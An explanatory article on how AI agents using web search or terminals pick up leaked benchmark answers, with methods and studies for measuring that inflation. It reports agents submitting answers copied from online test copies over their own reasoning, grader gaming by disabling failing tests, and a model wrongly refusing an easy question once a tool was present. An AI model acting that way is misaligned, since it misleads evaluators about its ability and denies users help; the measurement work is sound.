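# Score gaps between AI tests with and without tools, and what they reveal about leaked answers

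## Testing a model with and without tools

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models and track their progress. Developers of language models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT often run the same benchmark twice. In one run, the model gets only the question and has to answer from its training and its own reasoning. In the other, it can also use tools, such as searching the web or writing and running code. The score with tools is usually higher. Part of the increase can come from the model finding the answers in a web search instead of working them out, because many benchmarks are public, answers included.

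A model's with-tools score is the share of questions it gets right with tools, and its without-tools score is the share it gets right without them. The tool gap is the first minus the second, in percentage points. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 gives 65.0% with tools and 60.9% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, so the tool gap is 4.1 points. Two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, had gaps of 6.0 and 7.0 points on the same exam.

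Tools differ in how much access they give a model. A web search tool takes a query from the model and returns a list of results. A page-fetching tool returns the text of a page at a given address. Code execution runs a program and returns the output, so the model can do exact arithmetic or process an image. In Anthropic's runs of Humanity's Last Exam, the model had all three. A terminal lets the model type commands to a computer, where it can read files, install software and, unless somebody has cut the connection, download things from the internet. A model with a connected terminal can therefore search the web, even if the test's designers meant the terminal only for programming. With any of these tools, the model works in a loop in which it calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. A model that works this way is called an agent, and the full record of its run, including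 its reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned, is called the transcript.

Developers have reason to publish both scores because they measure different things. The without-tools score measures knowledge and reasoning. The with-tools score is closer to what somebody gets from a product with search and code built in, and it also depends on how well the model looks things up and checks its work. The gap can be very large for reasons other than leaked answers. On Chartography, a benchmark of 100 tasks in reading specialized charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with them. The tools were a container (an isolated computing environment) holding the image file and standard software, plus a tool for cropping images. Anthropic lists no search tool for that test, so the 43.6-point gap is much more likely to come from the model being able to zoom in on the charts than from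 it finding the answers on a web page.

Some developers publish only one of the two scores. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools but gives no score without them, so outsiders can't calculate the gap.

### One question, answered three ways

One of the sample questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is about hummingbirds. These birds have a small paired bone within the sheet of tendon where one of the tail muscles attaches, and the question asks how many paired tendons the bone supports. The answer is a single number.

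Without tools, a model given this question may remember the detail from an anatomy text in its training data, or work out a plausible number from what it knows about bird tails. With web search, it can look for papers on the tail muscles of hummingbirds, open an anatomical description, identify the bone and count the tendons. This is legitimate research, and a model that does it well has shown a useful skill.

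A third way for the model to reach the answer is to search for the wording of the question and find a copy of the exam with the correct answers listed beside the questions. The model then copies the number and submits it.

All three attempts get the same score. Evaluators use automatic graders to score thousands of answers. Phan and colleagues, for example, used a second language model, o3-mini, to compare each final answer with the correct one. Such a grader does not check how the model reached its answer. The third attempt therefore raises the with-tools score as much as the second, but it does not measure the model's knowledge of birds or its ability to do research.

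The third attempt is a case of answer leakage, because the model used its tools to get the answer from material it was not meant to have. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term search-time contamination for this kind of leakage through web search. The term applies when a retrieved source contains both the test question, or a near-duplicate of it, and the answer.

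Other researchers draw the line more widely. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels:

- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search returns web addresses that give away the name of the benchmark or the identifier of a question, before the model has opened any page.
- Question-context leakage: the model finds background to the question itself, for example the article from which somebody constructed it.
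- Explicit answer leakage: the retrieved content holds both the question and its correct answer.

Whether question-context leakage counts as a leak is debatable, because it depends on what the test is meant to measure. The hummingbird question presumably rests on an anatomical paper, and a model that finds the paper and counts the tendons has done sound research. But if a test is meant to measure reasoning and the source article states the conclusion outright, a model that finds the article can skip the reasoning the question was supposed to require.

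The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Background* on cheating says that a test result loses its validity when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood or intended. On this view, leakage can make a score wrong even if the model broke no rules, as when it finds a page of answers during a sensible search.

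### Leaks before the test and leaks during it

Answers can also reach a model during training, which is called training contamination. Developers train language models on large amounts of text, much of it from the web, and if that text includes a benchmark's questions or answers, the model may remember them. The model can recall those answers with or without tools, so training contamination can raise both scores and leave the gap about the same, or even shrink it. An answer that the model finds during the test raises only the with-tools score.

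A new test is the usual defence against training contamination, but it can fail. ArXivMath is a benchmark of research-level mathematics whose maintainers extract new problems every month from the abstracts of recent papers. Anthropic ran the June 2026 set of 49 problems on Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards. The model's training data also runs to June 2026. Anthropic warned that this data might include some of the abstracts and that it had not checked.

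Using a new benchmark protects much less against leakage during the test than against leakage during training. If a model's training ends in June and a benchmark comes out in August, the model cannot have memorized the benchmark. But if a laboratory runs the test in October, the model's search tool may find two months' worth of dataset copies, discussions and worked solutions. CAISI also notes that contamination at test time can occur even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

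Some benchmarks have this problem from the start because their designers build them from past events. If programmers fixed a bug years ago, the fix has been public for years, even if the bug only recently became a test question. Answers can also leak without internet access. CAISI lists several places in the test environment that can contain a solution, such as the recorded history of a codebase, leftover solution files or a configuration file that nobody expected the model to open.

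CAISI calls leakage during a test "solution contamination", which it defines as an agent solving a task with information that goes beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what would be available in the real situation the test imitates. The second condition is useful for deciding what a model may look up in a test with tools. A programmer fixing a bug at work may read documentation and search for similar problems, so a model may too, but the programmer cannot look up how somebody else will later fix the same bug.

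*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman on CAISI's research blog, describes grader gaming alongside solution contamination. In grader gaming, the model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. For example, if a task is to repair a program and the grader only checks that certain tests pass, a model may disable the failing test and leave the fault in place. The model gets credit for work it has not done, as it would with a leaked answer, but it has not found an answer. Preventing this requires a better grader, since hiding the answers does not help.

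### The benchmarks that recur

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was made by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and runs evaluations. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects; 24% are multiple-choice and the rest have a short exact answer. Phan and colleagues described the exam in *Nature* in January 2026, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They did not design HLE to test search, and they required questions to be "non-searchable". They passed a question on to human reviewers only if the leading models of the time had failed it. They released the 2,500 questions publicly and held back a private set to detect models overfitted to the public one. The release weakened the "non-searchable" requirement, because a question that no ordinary search could settle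 becomes easy to look up once the exam is on the web.

GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which its writers also meant to be hard to answer by searching. Developers usually report scores on a subset, GPQA Diamond. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the document released with that model, labels its GPQA Diamond scores "No tools". SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, each with a single correct answer, and is mainly used to measure what a model knows unaided. Search makes it far easier, even without cheating. Han and colleagues found that search agents retrieved copies of HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA, including the correct answers, from Hugging Face, a public site where researchers share data and models.

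MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. It was designed before today's search agents existed, and copies with the correct answers marked are freely available online.

OpenAI's BrowseComp is the only question-and-answer test in this group designed for search. Its questions ask for facts that are hard to find on the web but easy to check once found. OpenAI released the questions and answers in encrypted form, but the means of decrypting them are also public. Because every model is supposed to search, heavy use of the search tool is not a sign of leakage, which here means finding the answer in material about BrowseComp itself.

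The remaining two tests need a terminal. Cybench consists of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, in which the contestant breaks into a system or examines files to find a secret string called the flag. Competitors and organizers have posted walkthroughs of many of the challenges, sometimes including the flag. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python software. The model gets the code and a description of a fault, and automatic tests check its repair. The original repair is in later versions of the code, which anyone can download. Neither test is meant to measure web searching, but evaluators have sometimes left the internet connection on so that the model could install software it needed.

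The research group Epoch AI rates the contamination risk of SWE-bench Verified as high. OpenAI published this version of the test in August 2024 and moved away from it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the test increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Evaluators usually report a single score for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified because the tasks require a terminal. Without a separate score for the model working without tools, evidence of leaked answers has to come from elsewhere.

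### When one model gains more than the others

As of February 2026, Google DeepMind gives HLE scores with and without tools for five models. The runs with tools had code execution and a search tool with a blocklist, which keeps listed sites or search terms out of the results.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Tool gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 |
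| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 45.5% | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.2% | 49.0% | 15.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained more than twice as much from tools as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. It may have made more use of copies of the exam that the blocklist missed. But it also had the lowest score without tools, so it had the most questions left to get right, and it may just have been good at research. The table is compatible with either explanation, so a much larger gain from tools doesn't by itself show that a model found the answers.

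## What the gap between the two scores is made of

To separate what a model like Claude Sonnet 4.6 gains from research and what it gains from copied answers, imagine a third run. The model has the same tools as in the ordinary with-tools run, but the evaluator has blocked every source that leaks an answer. Call the score from this run B, the ordinary with-tools score W and the without-tools score N. The tool gap then splits into two parts:

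W − N = (B − N) + (W − B)

The honest gain, B − N, is how much tools add to the score when the model cannot reach the test's answers. The leakage gain, W − B, is how much the score drops once the leaks are removed.

Blocking a leak makes no difference to a question on which the model never met one, apart from random variation between runs. So the leakage gain comes only from the leaked questions:

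leakage gain = leaked share × (accuracy on leaked questions − accuracy on the same questions, with tools, without the leak)

The model's without-tools accuracy is the wrong figure to subtract in the last term, because search might have helped the model find the answer even without the leak. Its accuracy on the unleaked questions is also wrong, because those questions may be easier or harder than the leaked ones.

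Accuracy is between 0% and 100%, so the difference in brackets is at most 1, and the leakage gain cannot exceed the leaked share. The two are equal only if the model gets every leaked question right and would otherwise have got every one of them wrong. An evaluator who has counted the leaks can therefore put an upper limit on the gain without re-running any questions. The limit fails if the evaluator has missed some of the leaks.

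### A test with 40 leaked questions

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. A model gets 400 right without tools and 520 right with them, so the tool gap is 12 percentage points. On 40 of the questions, its search tool returns the answer from a copy of the test, and the model gets 38 right. When the evaluator blocks the copy and reruns those 40 questions, the model gets 18 right.

Leakage accounts for 0.04 × (0.95 − 0.45) = 0.02, or 2 points, of the 12-point gap, and the other 10 points are legitimate gains from using tools. Attributing all 38 correct answers to the leak would give 3.8 points, nearly twice the true figure. Without the second run, the evaluator would still know that leakage explains at most 4 points.

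Now take a second model with the same two scores, but with 120 leaked questions.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Without-tools score | 40% | 40% |
| With-tools score | 52% | 52% |
| Tool gap (points) | 12 | 12 |
| Leaked questions | 40 | 120 |
| Right with the leak | 38 | 118 |
| Right with the leak blocked | 18 | 18 |
| Leakage gain (points) | 2 | 10 |
| Honest gain (points) | 10 | 2 |

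Somebody who sees only the published scores can't tell these models apart.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator blocks only the leak. If the evaluator removes legitimate sources too, the re-run score will be too low and the leakage gain will look too large. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of search agents, gave six models a search tool over a fixed collection of documents, then removed every document that supported the correct answer. The models solved an average of 26.1% of questions with no tools and only 6.2% with the depleted search tool, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right.

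### Honest reasons for a gain

Examiners met the same problem when they let students use calculators. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes how the US National Assessment of Educational Progress sorted its mathematics questions into calculator-inactive, calculator-neutral and calculator-active ones. AI tests also mix questions that depend on tools to different degrees, and the score gap is an average over them. The same model can therefore gain a lot from legitimate tool use on one test and almost nothing on another.

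The most obvious way tools raise scores is by letting a model look up facts it doesn't know. *AgentHop* (2026) tests whether models can combine evidence from scientific papers that cite one another. DeepSeek-chat scored 18.3% without tools and 56.4% with them, and GPT-5.3 codex went from 48.6% to 82.5%. Most of the rise came from following references and reading the papers, while keyword search added only about 3 points for each model.

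A placebo can test whether such gains come from the information. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) tested how well nine models could find the code that needed changing in 500 software problems. All the models could search and read files. Some runs added tools that searched the code by meaning or mapped how its parts connect. In the placebo runs, these extra tools looked identical but returned random code from the same project. The real tools raised the score of one small model, Qwen3-4B, from 11.4% to 21.4%. For most models, the placebo changed the score by about a point or less.

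Bellam also gave some models the right code directly, mixed with irrelevant lines. The 4B model then answered correctly about three fifths as often as the 32B model, and a 1.7B model about a fifth as often. A model can fail to use an answer that a tool returns, so accuracy on leaked questions can be below 100%.

Exact calculation can produce a bigger gain than search. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice questions about the chemistry of water and minerals, each of which requires a numerical simulation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.0% without tools and 83.5% when it could read and write files and run the simulator in an isolated workspace. It had no search tool, so it could not copy answers from a web page.

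*PHYRD* (2026) compares 209 pairs of physics answers from five models, with and without tools. Calculation errors fell from 123 without tools to 67 with them, while conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. The two settings also differed in how much reasoning they allowed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools, but one would expect this pattern from access to a computer.

Code can do more than arithmetic. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, point out that a short program can check ten million cases, while a model that wrote out each check in words would run out of space. They gave two versions of a model, one with Python and one text-only, 256 attempts at each of 512 hard mathematics problems. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the Python version and 1.8% only by the text-only version. The Python version had also had extra training,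 which may explain part of the difference.

Models also use tools to check a draft answer. In one of Lin and Xu's examples, the model derived a candidate value from a simple case, tested it numerically on others and then set out to prove it. The search agents studied in *LiveBrowseComp* did something similar with facts, often guessing first and then searching for confirmation. The paper traced where the information in each search query first appeared, and for every model, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved.

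Checking raises the score only if the draft was wrong and the model corrects it. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two agents that answer questions about images by running code on them. Most of the tool calls confirmed answers that the agents could have reached without tools. At least one of two versions without tools could also solve 93% of the problems that one agent solved with tools, and 96% of those that the other solved.

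Finally, runs with tools tend to be longer. *LiveBrowseComp* let a model with tools take up to 250 steps and use a context of up to 256,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). For runs without tools, it capped output at 8,192 tokens for one model and 16,384 for another. Some of the score gap could come from extra thinking.

It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from extra length, but three experiments suggest that extra length is often not enough. Zhang and colleagues asked models to reason step by step without the simulator, which made one model's output 140 times as long and another's 29 times as long. The first model gained 6 points and the second lost 4. Bellam's placebo runs allowed as many steps as the real ones and mostly produced no gain. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) left a working program and its output in view but stopped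 the models from running more code. The models could still reflect and revise, but their accuracy stayed below 1%.

### When tools lower the score

The honest gain can also be negative. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, divide the gap into gains and harms:

tool gap = (share failed without tools × fraction of these now right) − (share solved without tools × fraction of these now wrong)

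In the chemistry test, for example, Opus 4.6 answered 97 questions correctly only with the simulator and 14 correctly only without it. The net gain of 83 questions out of 200 is the 41.5-point gap.

Sometimes the harms of having tools are larger than the gains. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models easy questions along with a related tool that didn't help answer them. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, even though it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. It could identify an anemometer without tools, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information.

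Web search can also lower scores on realistic work. In *PRBench* (2025), turning search on lowered the scores of three of five models on hard finance tasks. The paper attributes this mainly to the models relying on outside sources instead of writing a coherent answer. The effect of tools also depends on the software that runs the model. *AlphaDiana* (2026) ran the same two models on the same two tests in two agent programs, with and without tools. Removing the tools lowered average accuracy in three of the four model-test combinations with one program and raised it in three of the four with the other.

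The gain from leaked answers can be larger than the whole gap between the scores with and without tools. If the distraction of using tools lowers a model's score by 3 points and leaked answers raise it by 5, the published gap is only 2 points.

### Models trained to work with tools

A large gap can also come from an unusually low score without tools. A model trained to search may look things up where another model would answer from memory. Without search, such a model has to work in a way it hasn't practised, and its low score widens the gap even if no answers leaked.

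The search agent in *REDSearcher* (2026) fits this description, with a strong score with tools and the lowest score without them of the systems its developers compared. They interpret the large gap as a sign that the agent searches well and relies little on memorized facts. That reading is reasonable, but leaked answers could produce the same two scores.

However, training a model with tools does not have to weaken its performance without them. Ma and colleagues trained two image models with a tool for cropping and zooming, and trained copies of both without it. When they tested the models without the tool, the accuracy of each model and its copy differed by less than a point. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) also found that models trained to use tools scored within 0.3 points of the original models on a school mathematics test taken without tools.

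How an evaluator removes the tools may matter more. When Ma and colleagues described the cropping tool to the models but forbade them to use it, accuracy was 5.8 points lower for one model and 13.0 points lower for the other than when they didn't mention the tool. Using the lower scores as the without-tools scores would exaggerate how much the tool helps.

### Why leakage may not show in the gap

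A high score without tools limits how large the gap can be. A model that scores 94% without tools can gain at most 6 points with them, whatever it finds online. Suppose that its search tool returns leaked answers on 300 of 1,000 questions, that it gets all 300 right, and that it would have got 288 of them right with the leak blocked. The leaked share is 30%, but the leakage gain is only 1.2 points. The leak barely inflates the score, but the small gap doesn't show that the search tool returned no leaked answers. A weaker model with the same tool could gain far more.

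Training contamination hides leakage in a different way, by raising the without-tools score. Suppose the second model in the invented test gets the same 18 of its 120 leaked questions right without tools, but also memorized the answers to another 100 of them during training. Its without-tools score would be 50% instead of 40%. Its with-tools score would still be 52%, because it was already getting those 100 questions right by copying. The gap would shrink from 12 points to 2. The leakage gain would fall to zero, since the model could get the same leaked questions right without the leak, but the 52% would be just as inflated as before.

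### Old questions and fresh ones

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) mainly examines how much search agents rely on what they already know. It first tests six models without tools on four older benchmarks: BrowseComp, a Chinese counterpart called BrowseComp-ZH, Humanity's Last Exam, and GAIA, a test of general assistants. With four attempts per question, the models solved between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions, and 38.9% on average. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp without searching.

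A model with broad general knowledge can work out some answers from the clues, as the researchers stress, so these scores don't prove that the models had seen the questions in training. Either way, prior knowledge narrows the gap. With tools, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored similarly on BrowseComp, at 73.0% and 69.8%, but MiniMax had gained 28.5 points from tools, while DeepSeek had started at 20.4% and gained 49.4. However, the researchers switched off DeepSeek's extended reasoning in the runs without tools, which may have lowered its starting score and widened its gap.

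They then built a test that models could not answer from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they put the test together. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes, and the researchers filtered out widely reported events. One question, for instance, leads to an eight-minute film from March 2026 through clues about the names of its production companies. Checkers dropped a question if they could replace all the recent evidence with older pages, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

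Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With tools, 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's abstract reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but the scores in its results table show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points. Seed 2.0 fell the most, from 77.3% to 41.5%. DeepSeek v3.2, the weakest of the 11 on BrowseComp, fell the least and outscored five of the others on the new questions.

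The new questions do not seem harder to research. People using web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. The researchers conclude that the models had been relying on memory, and the near-zero scores without tools support this. But BrowseComp had been public since 2025, long enough for its answers to spread online, while the new test had not been public that long. Some of the drop could therefore come from models no longer finding leaked answers online, as well as from no longer being able to rely on memory, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

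## Search results that contain the test itself

A more direct way to find leaked answers is to record every page a search tool returns and check whether any of them contain the test. Han and colleagues at Scale AI did this in mid-2025 and published the results that August. They also reran the tests with certain pages blocked to estimate how much of the score depended on those pages.

### How a gated test ends up in search results

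The official copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face are gated, so visitors have to get access before they can see the files. The datasets also contain a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find a test in their training data and remove it.

Neither measure works once somebody with access uploads the dataset again without the gate, whether deliberately or without thinking. Han and colleagues found several such copies, and some uploaders had removed the canary string. Hugging Face shows a preview of each dataset on its page, so a search tool that can read the preview gets the questions and answers as ordinary text.

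An agent can come across such a copy without looking for the test, because it searches for phrases from the question and few pages match those phrases better than one that contains the whole question. In one run on HLE, an agent worked out a wrong answer, compared it with the one listed in the dataset, and submitted the listed one. In other runs, agents wrote in their reasoning that they had found the question and its answer on Hugging Face. When Han and colleagues published the HLE example, they blacked out the reasoning and the answer to avoid creating another leak.

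### Three agents and nearly 9,000 runs each

Han and colleagues tested three agents from Perplexity, an AI search company: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They chose these agents because Perplexity lets customers block particular websites, restrict a search to particular websites and filter pages by date. The agents received the same prompts that models get when tested without search. Each agent answered the 2,500 HLE questions and the 4,326 SimpleQA questions once, and the full set of GPQA questions four times (1,792 runs).

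A short program then checked the addresses of the retrieved pages and marked a run as leaked if any address contained both "huggingface" and the name of the test, such as "hle" or "gpqa". The table shows the shares of runs marked as leaked, excluding runs that failed for technical reasons.

| Test | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.36% (84 of 2,500) | 3.44% (86 of 2,497) | 3.36% (80 of 2,379) |
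| SimpleQA | 1.20% (52 of 4,326) | 1.11% (48 of 4,326) | 0.99% (43 of 4,326) |
| GPQA | 2.34% (42 of 1,792) | 1.90% (34 of 1,792) | 4.15% (74 of 1,781) |

This check can miss leaks. It covers only Hugging Face, and it misses copies there that have unexpected names. The published code is also case-sensitive, so it would miss an address containing "HLE" unless the addresses had already been converted to lower case.

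It can also count leaks that did not happen. The letters "hle" occur in "athlete", so a Hugging Face dataset about athletes would count as a copy of the exam. Even an agent that found a real copy may not have seen the answer to the question it was working on. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, from June 2026, tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open search agent, on 149 medical questions from HLE. The agent's search results included a suspicious address for 72 of the questions, but it retrieved a page with both the question and the answer for only 3. That paper's list of suspicious addresses included GitHub and exam-preparation sites and was much broader than Scale AI's, so Han and colleagues probably overcounted by much less.

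### Were the leaked questions just easier?

On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on leaked questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research's was 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro got every leaked question right, which was about 7 points above their accuracy on the rest. Sonar Deep Research did only 1.3 points better on the leaked questions. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the leaked questions, and sometimes slightly worse.

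These differences are weak evidence of how much the leaks helped, because the leaked questions are not a random sample. Unusual names and terms in a question may lead a search tool both to the copied test and to good ordinary sources, so the agent might have answered correctly without the leak. The bias can also go the other way, because an agent may search longer when a question is hard, which gives it more chances to find a copy.

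Han and colleagues therefore reran the leaked questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Because the questions were the same, their difficulty could not explain the drop. On GPQA, blocking also lowered the accuracy of Sonar Deep Research, even though that agent had seemed to gain nothing from the leaks. It probably seemed that way because the leaked GPQA questions were harder than the others, which offset the help from the copies.

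The 15-point figure is rough. On Sonar Pro's 84 leaked HLE questions, it would amount to about 13 answers. In the abstract of a later version for the NeurIPS conference, Han and colleagues mention the drop but no longer give a number. The figure may understate the effect of leaks, because an agent that can't open Hugging Face may find the same answers on another site. It may also overstate the effect, because the block removed everything on Hugging Face, including pages that an agent could legitimately use, though this probably matters little for questions on topics such as hummingbird bones.

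### Five search conditions

Han and colleagues also ran the complete tests under five conditions. In the default condition, the agents could search the whole web, including any copies of the tests.

For the no-search condition, the researchers gave Perplexity an empty list of permitted websites. Unrestricted search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE and more than doubled it on SimpleQA, compared with no search. GPQA scores hardly differed across the five conditions. The agents could apparently answer most of the GPQA questions they got right without looking anything up, so a search tool or a leak could add little to their scores.

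When Hugging Face was blocked for the whole test, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell modestly, and much less than they did without search. A large drop was hardly possible, because only 1% to 3% of the questions on those two tests had leaked through Hugging Face.

Next, as a stress test, the researchers let the agents search only Hugging Face, which left the copied tests within reach but removed nearly all the ordinary sources. On HLE and SimpleQA, the agents scored much lower than in the fifth condition, which excluded the copies and kept the older web. If the copies had caused most of the tool gap, the agents should have done almost as well with Hugging Face alone as with the whole web.

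The fifth condition, a date cutoff, let the agents search the whole web, but only for pages from before the test's release, when there was no published test to copy. Their scores on HLE and SimpleQA stayed well above the no-search scores, so much of the benefit of search came from pages unrelated to the test. But the scores were lower than in the default condition, and the drop was especially visible for Sonar Deep Research on HLE.

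Part of that drop may come from leaks outside Hugging Face, for example on personal blogs or in research papers that print sample questions. But the date cutoff also removes recent pages that aren't leaks, such as an anatomy paper from the spring of 2025 that might help with an HLE question. The filter relied on the dates in Perplexity's index, and Perplexity told the researchers that pages without a recorded date might get through.

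Blocking Hugging Face leaves leaks on other sites in place, so the resulting drop in score is probably smaller than the true gain from leakage. The date cutoff also removes legitimate sources, so its drop is probably larger than the true gain, if the filter caught most of the recent pages. The true gain would then be between the two drops. Even a perfect cutoff would miss some leaks, because some question writers take their material from pages that were online before the test existed.

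### Half a point on Humanity's Last Exam

The leaked share and the result of the blocking test give an estimate of how much Hugging Face inflated the HLE scores:

leakage gain = 0.034 × 15 points ≈ 0.5 points

The leaked share sets an upper limit of 3.4 points. The tool gap was much larger. For example, if Sonar Deep Research had scored 7% without search and 21% with it, the gap would be 14 points, and half a point would be less than a twentieth of that.

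So copies on Hugging Face explain very little of why search helped these agents. The estimate does not cover copies on other websites, and the lower scores under the date cutoff suggest that those copies also helped.

Half a point can still matter when models have similar scores. Han and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 beat the smaller o4-mini by only 2.2 points on HLE. A leak that added half a point would not have reversed that order, but one that added close to the 3.4-point ceiling could have if it helped only one of the models.

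Han and colleagues were more worried about trust in the results and about leaks multiplying over time. Whenever somebody publishes a search agent's logs, the questions and answers in them become new pages for other agents to find. The researchers still published their own complete logs on Hugging Face so that others could check their work.

### Other agents and later measurements

Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found that they almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face. They guessed that these companies' search tools could not read the dataset previews. They did not test these agents under the five conditions, because the companies offered too few search filters. The finding suggests that these agents got few answers from Hugging Face in mid-2025, but they may have found answers elsewhere. The researchers had also asked for several copies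 of HLE to be removed or gated, so a repeat of the experiment might find fewer leaks even if the agents had not changed.

By February 2026, a Claude model was finding HLE answers online. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, it blocked Hugging Face and more than 20 other address patterns, covering homework-help sites, a Hacker News discussion, a post on X and several research papers. Presumably, people had posted or discussed exam questions in each of these places. The model still found some answers. After the release, an improved check found three more cases, and Anthropic lowered the score from the 53.1% in Google DeepMind's table to 53.0%. Because these cases occurred despite a blocklist, they do not show how often the model would have found answers without one.

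Older tests can leak far more. The study that included the 149-question experiment also ran Gemini Deep Research on 100 MedQA questions, and for 60 of them the agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer. Yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could have added very little. Another commercial agent, Step Deep Research, opened such pages for 9 of the same questions, and a third, Valyu, for none. Valyu seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research, instead of the general web. Leaks still affected 78% of its questions on PubMedQA, a test built from PubMed articles.

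The leaked share also varied widely between tests for the same agent. Tongyi Deep Research retrieved answers to nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, an older test based on Indian medical entrance exams, but only about 1% of those from the newer MedXpertQA. On the medical questions from HLE, the leaked share was 2%, close to Scale AI's 3.4%, but that 2% was only three questions, too few to support a firm conclusion.

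The same researchers write that leakage can inflate scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on those HLE questions. The 4% figure appears to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on those without a suspicious address in the search results (20.8%). It therefore has the same weakness as the first comparison at Scale AI, because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. Also, if the agent found answer pages for only 3 of the 149 questions, those pages can have added at most 2 points.

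In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models on BrowseComp and compared results with and without the leaks blocked. They counted a run as leaked only if a search for suspicious addresses and queries flagged its transcript and a language model judged that the returned page closely matched the question. Requiring both avoids some of the false alarms that come from looking at addresses alone.

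| Model | Leaked share | Accuracy on leaked questions | Same questions, leaks blocked | Overall score | Overall score, leaks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 63.4% | 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.3% | 70.8% |

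For three of the five models, leaks added about half a point or less, as with the estimate for HLE. Agents-A1 gained ten times as much because it retrieved leaked answers more often than the others and depended on them more. Without them, its accuracy on those questions fell by 45 points, which halved it. Multiplying that fall by the share of questions with leaked answers gives its overall loss of 5.1 points. Apodex-mini retrieved leaked answers for a larger share of questions than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but lost less without them, because it could still answer most of those questions.

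A 5-point loss can change a ranking. Pang and colleagues built a search agent, Glasseeker-9B, which scored 61.6% with the leaks blocked. Agents-A1 was ahead of it before the block and behind it afterwards. Pang and colleagues had an obvious interest in that result. Their block covered Hugging Face dataset pages and GitHub repositories and restricted access to local files, so some of the loss could come from legitimate material that the agents could no longer use.

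The leaks in these runs came from dataset copies on Hugging Face, data files and an issue report on GitHub, research papers that listed the correct answers to sample questions, and the logs of earlier agents that had taken the same test. Han and colleagues had warned about such logs a year earlier.

Anthropic found a smaller effect on BrowseComp when it tested several copies of Opus 4.6 working together. An improved check found leaked or otherwise unintended solutions to 11 of the 1,266 questions. The system still got 8 of the 11 right after Anthropic removed the leaks, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

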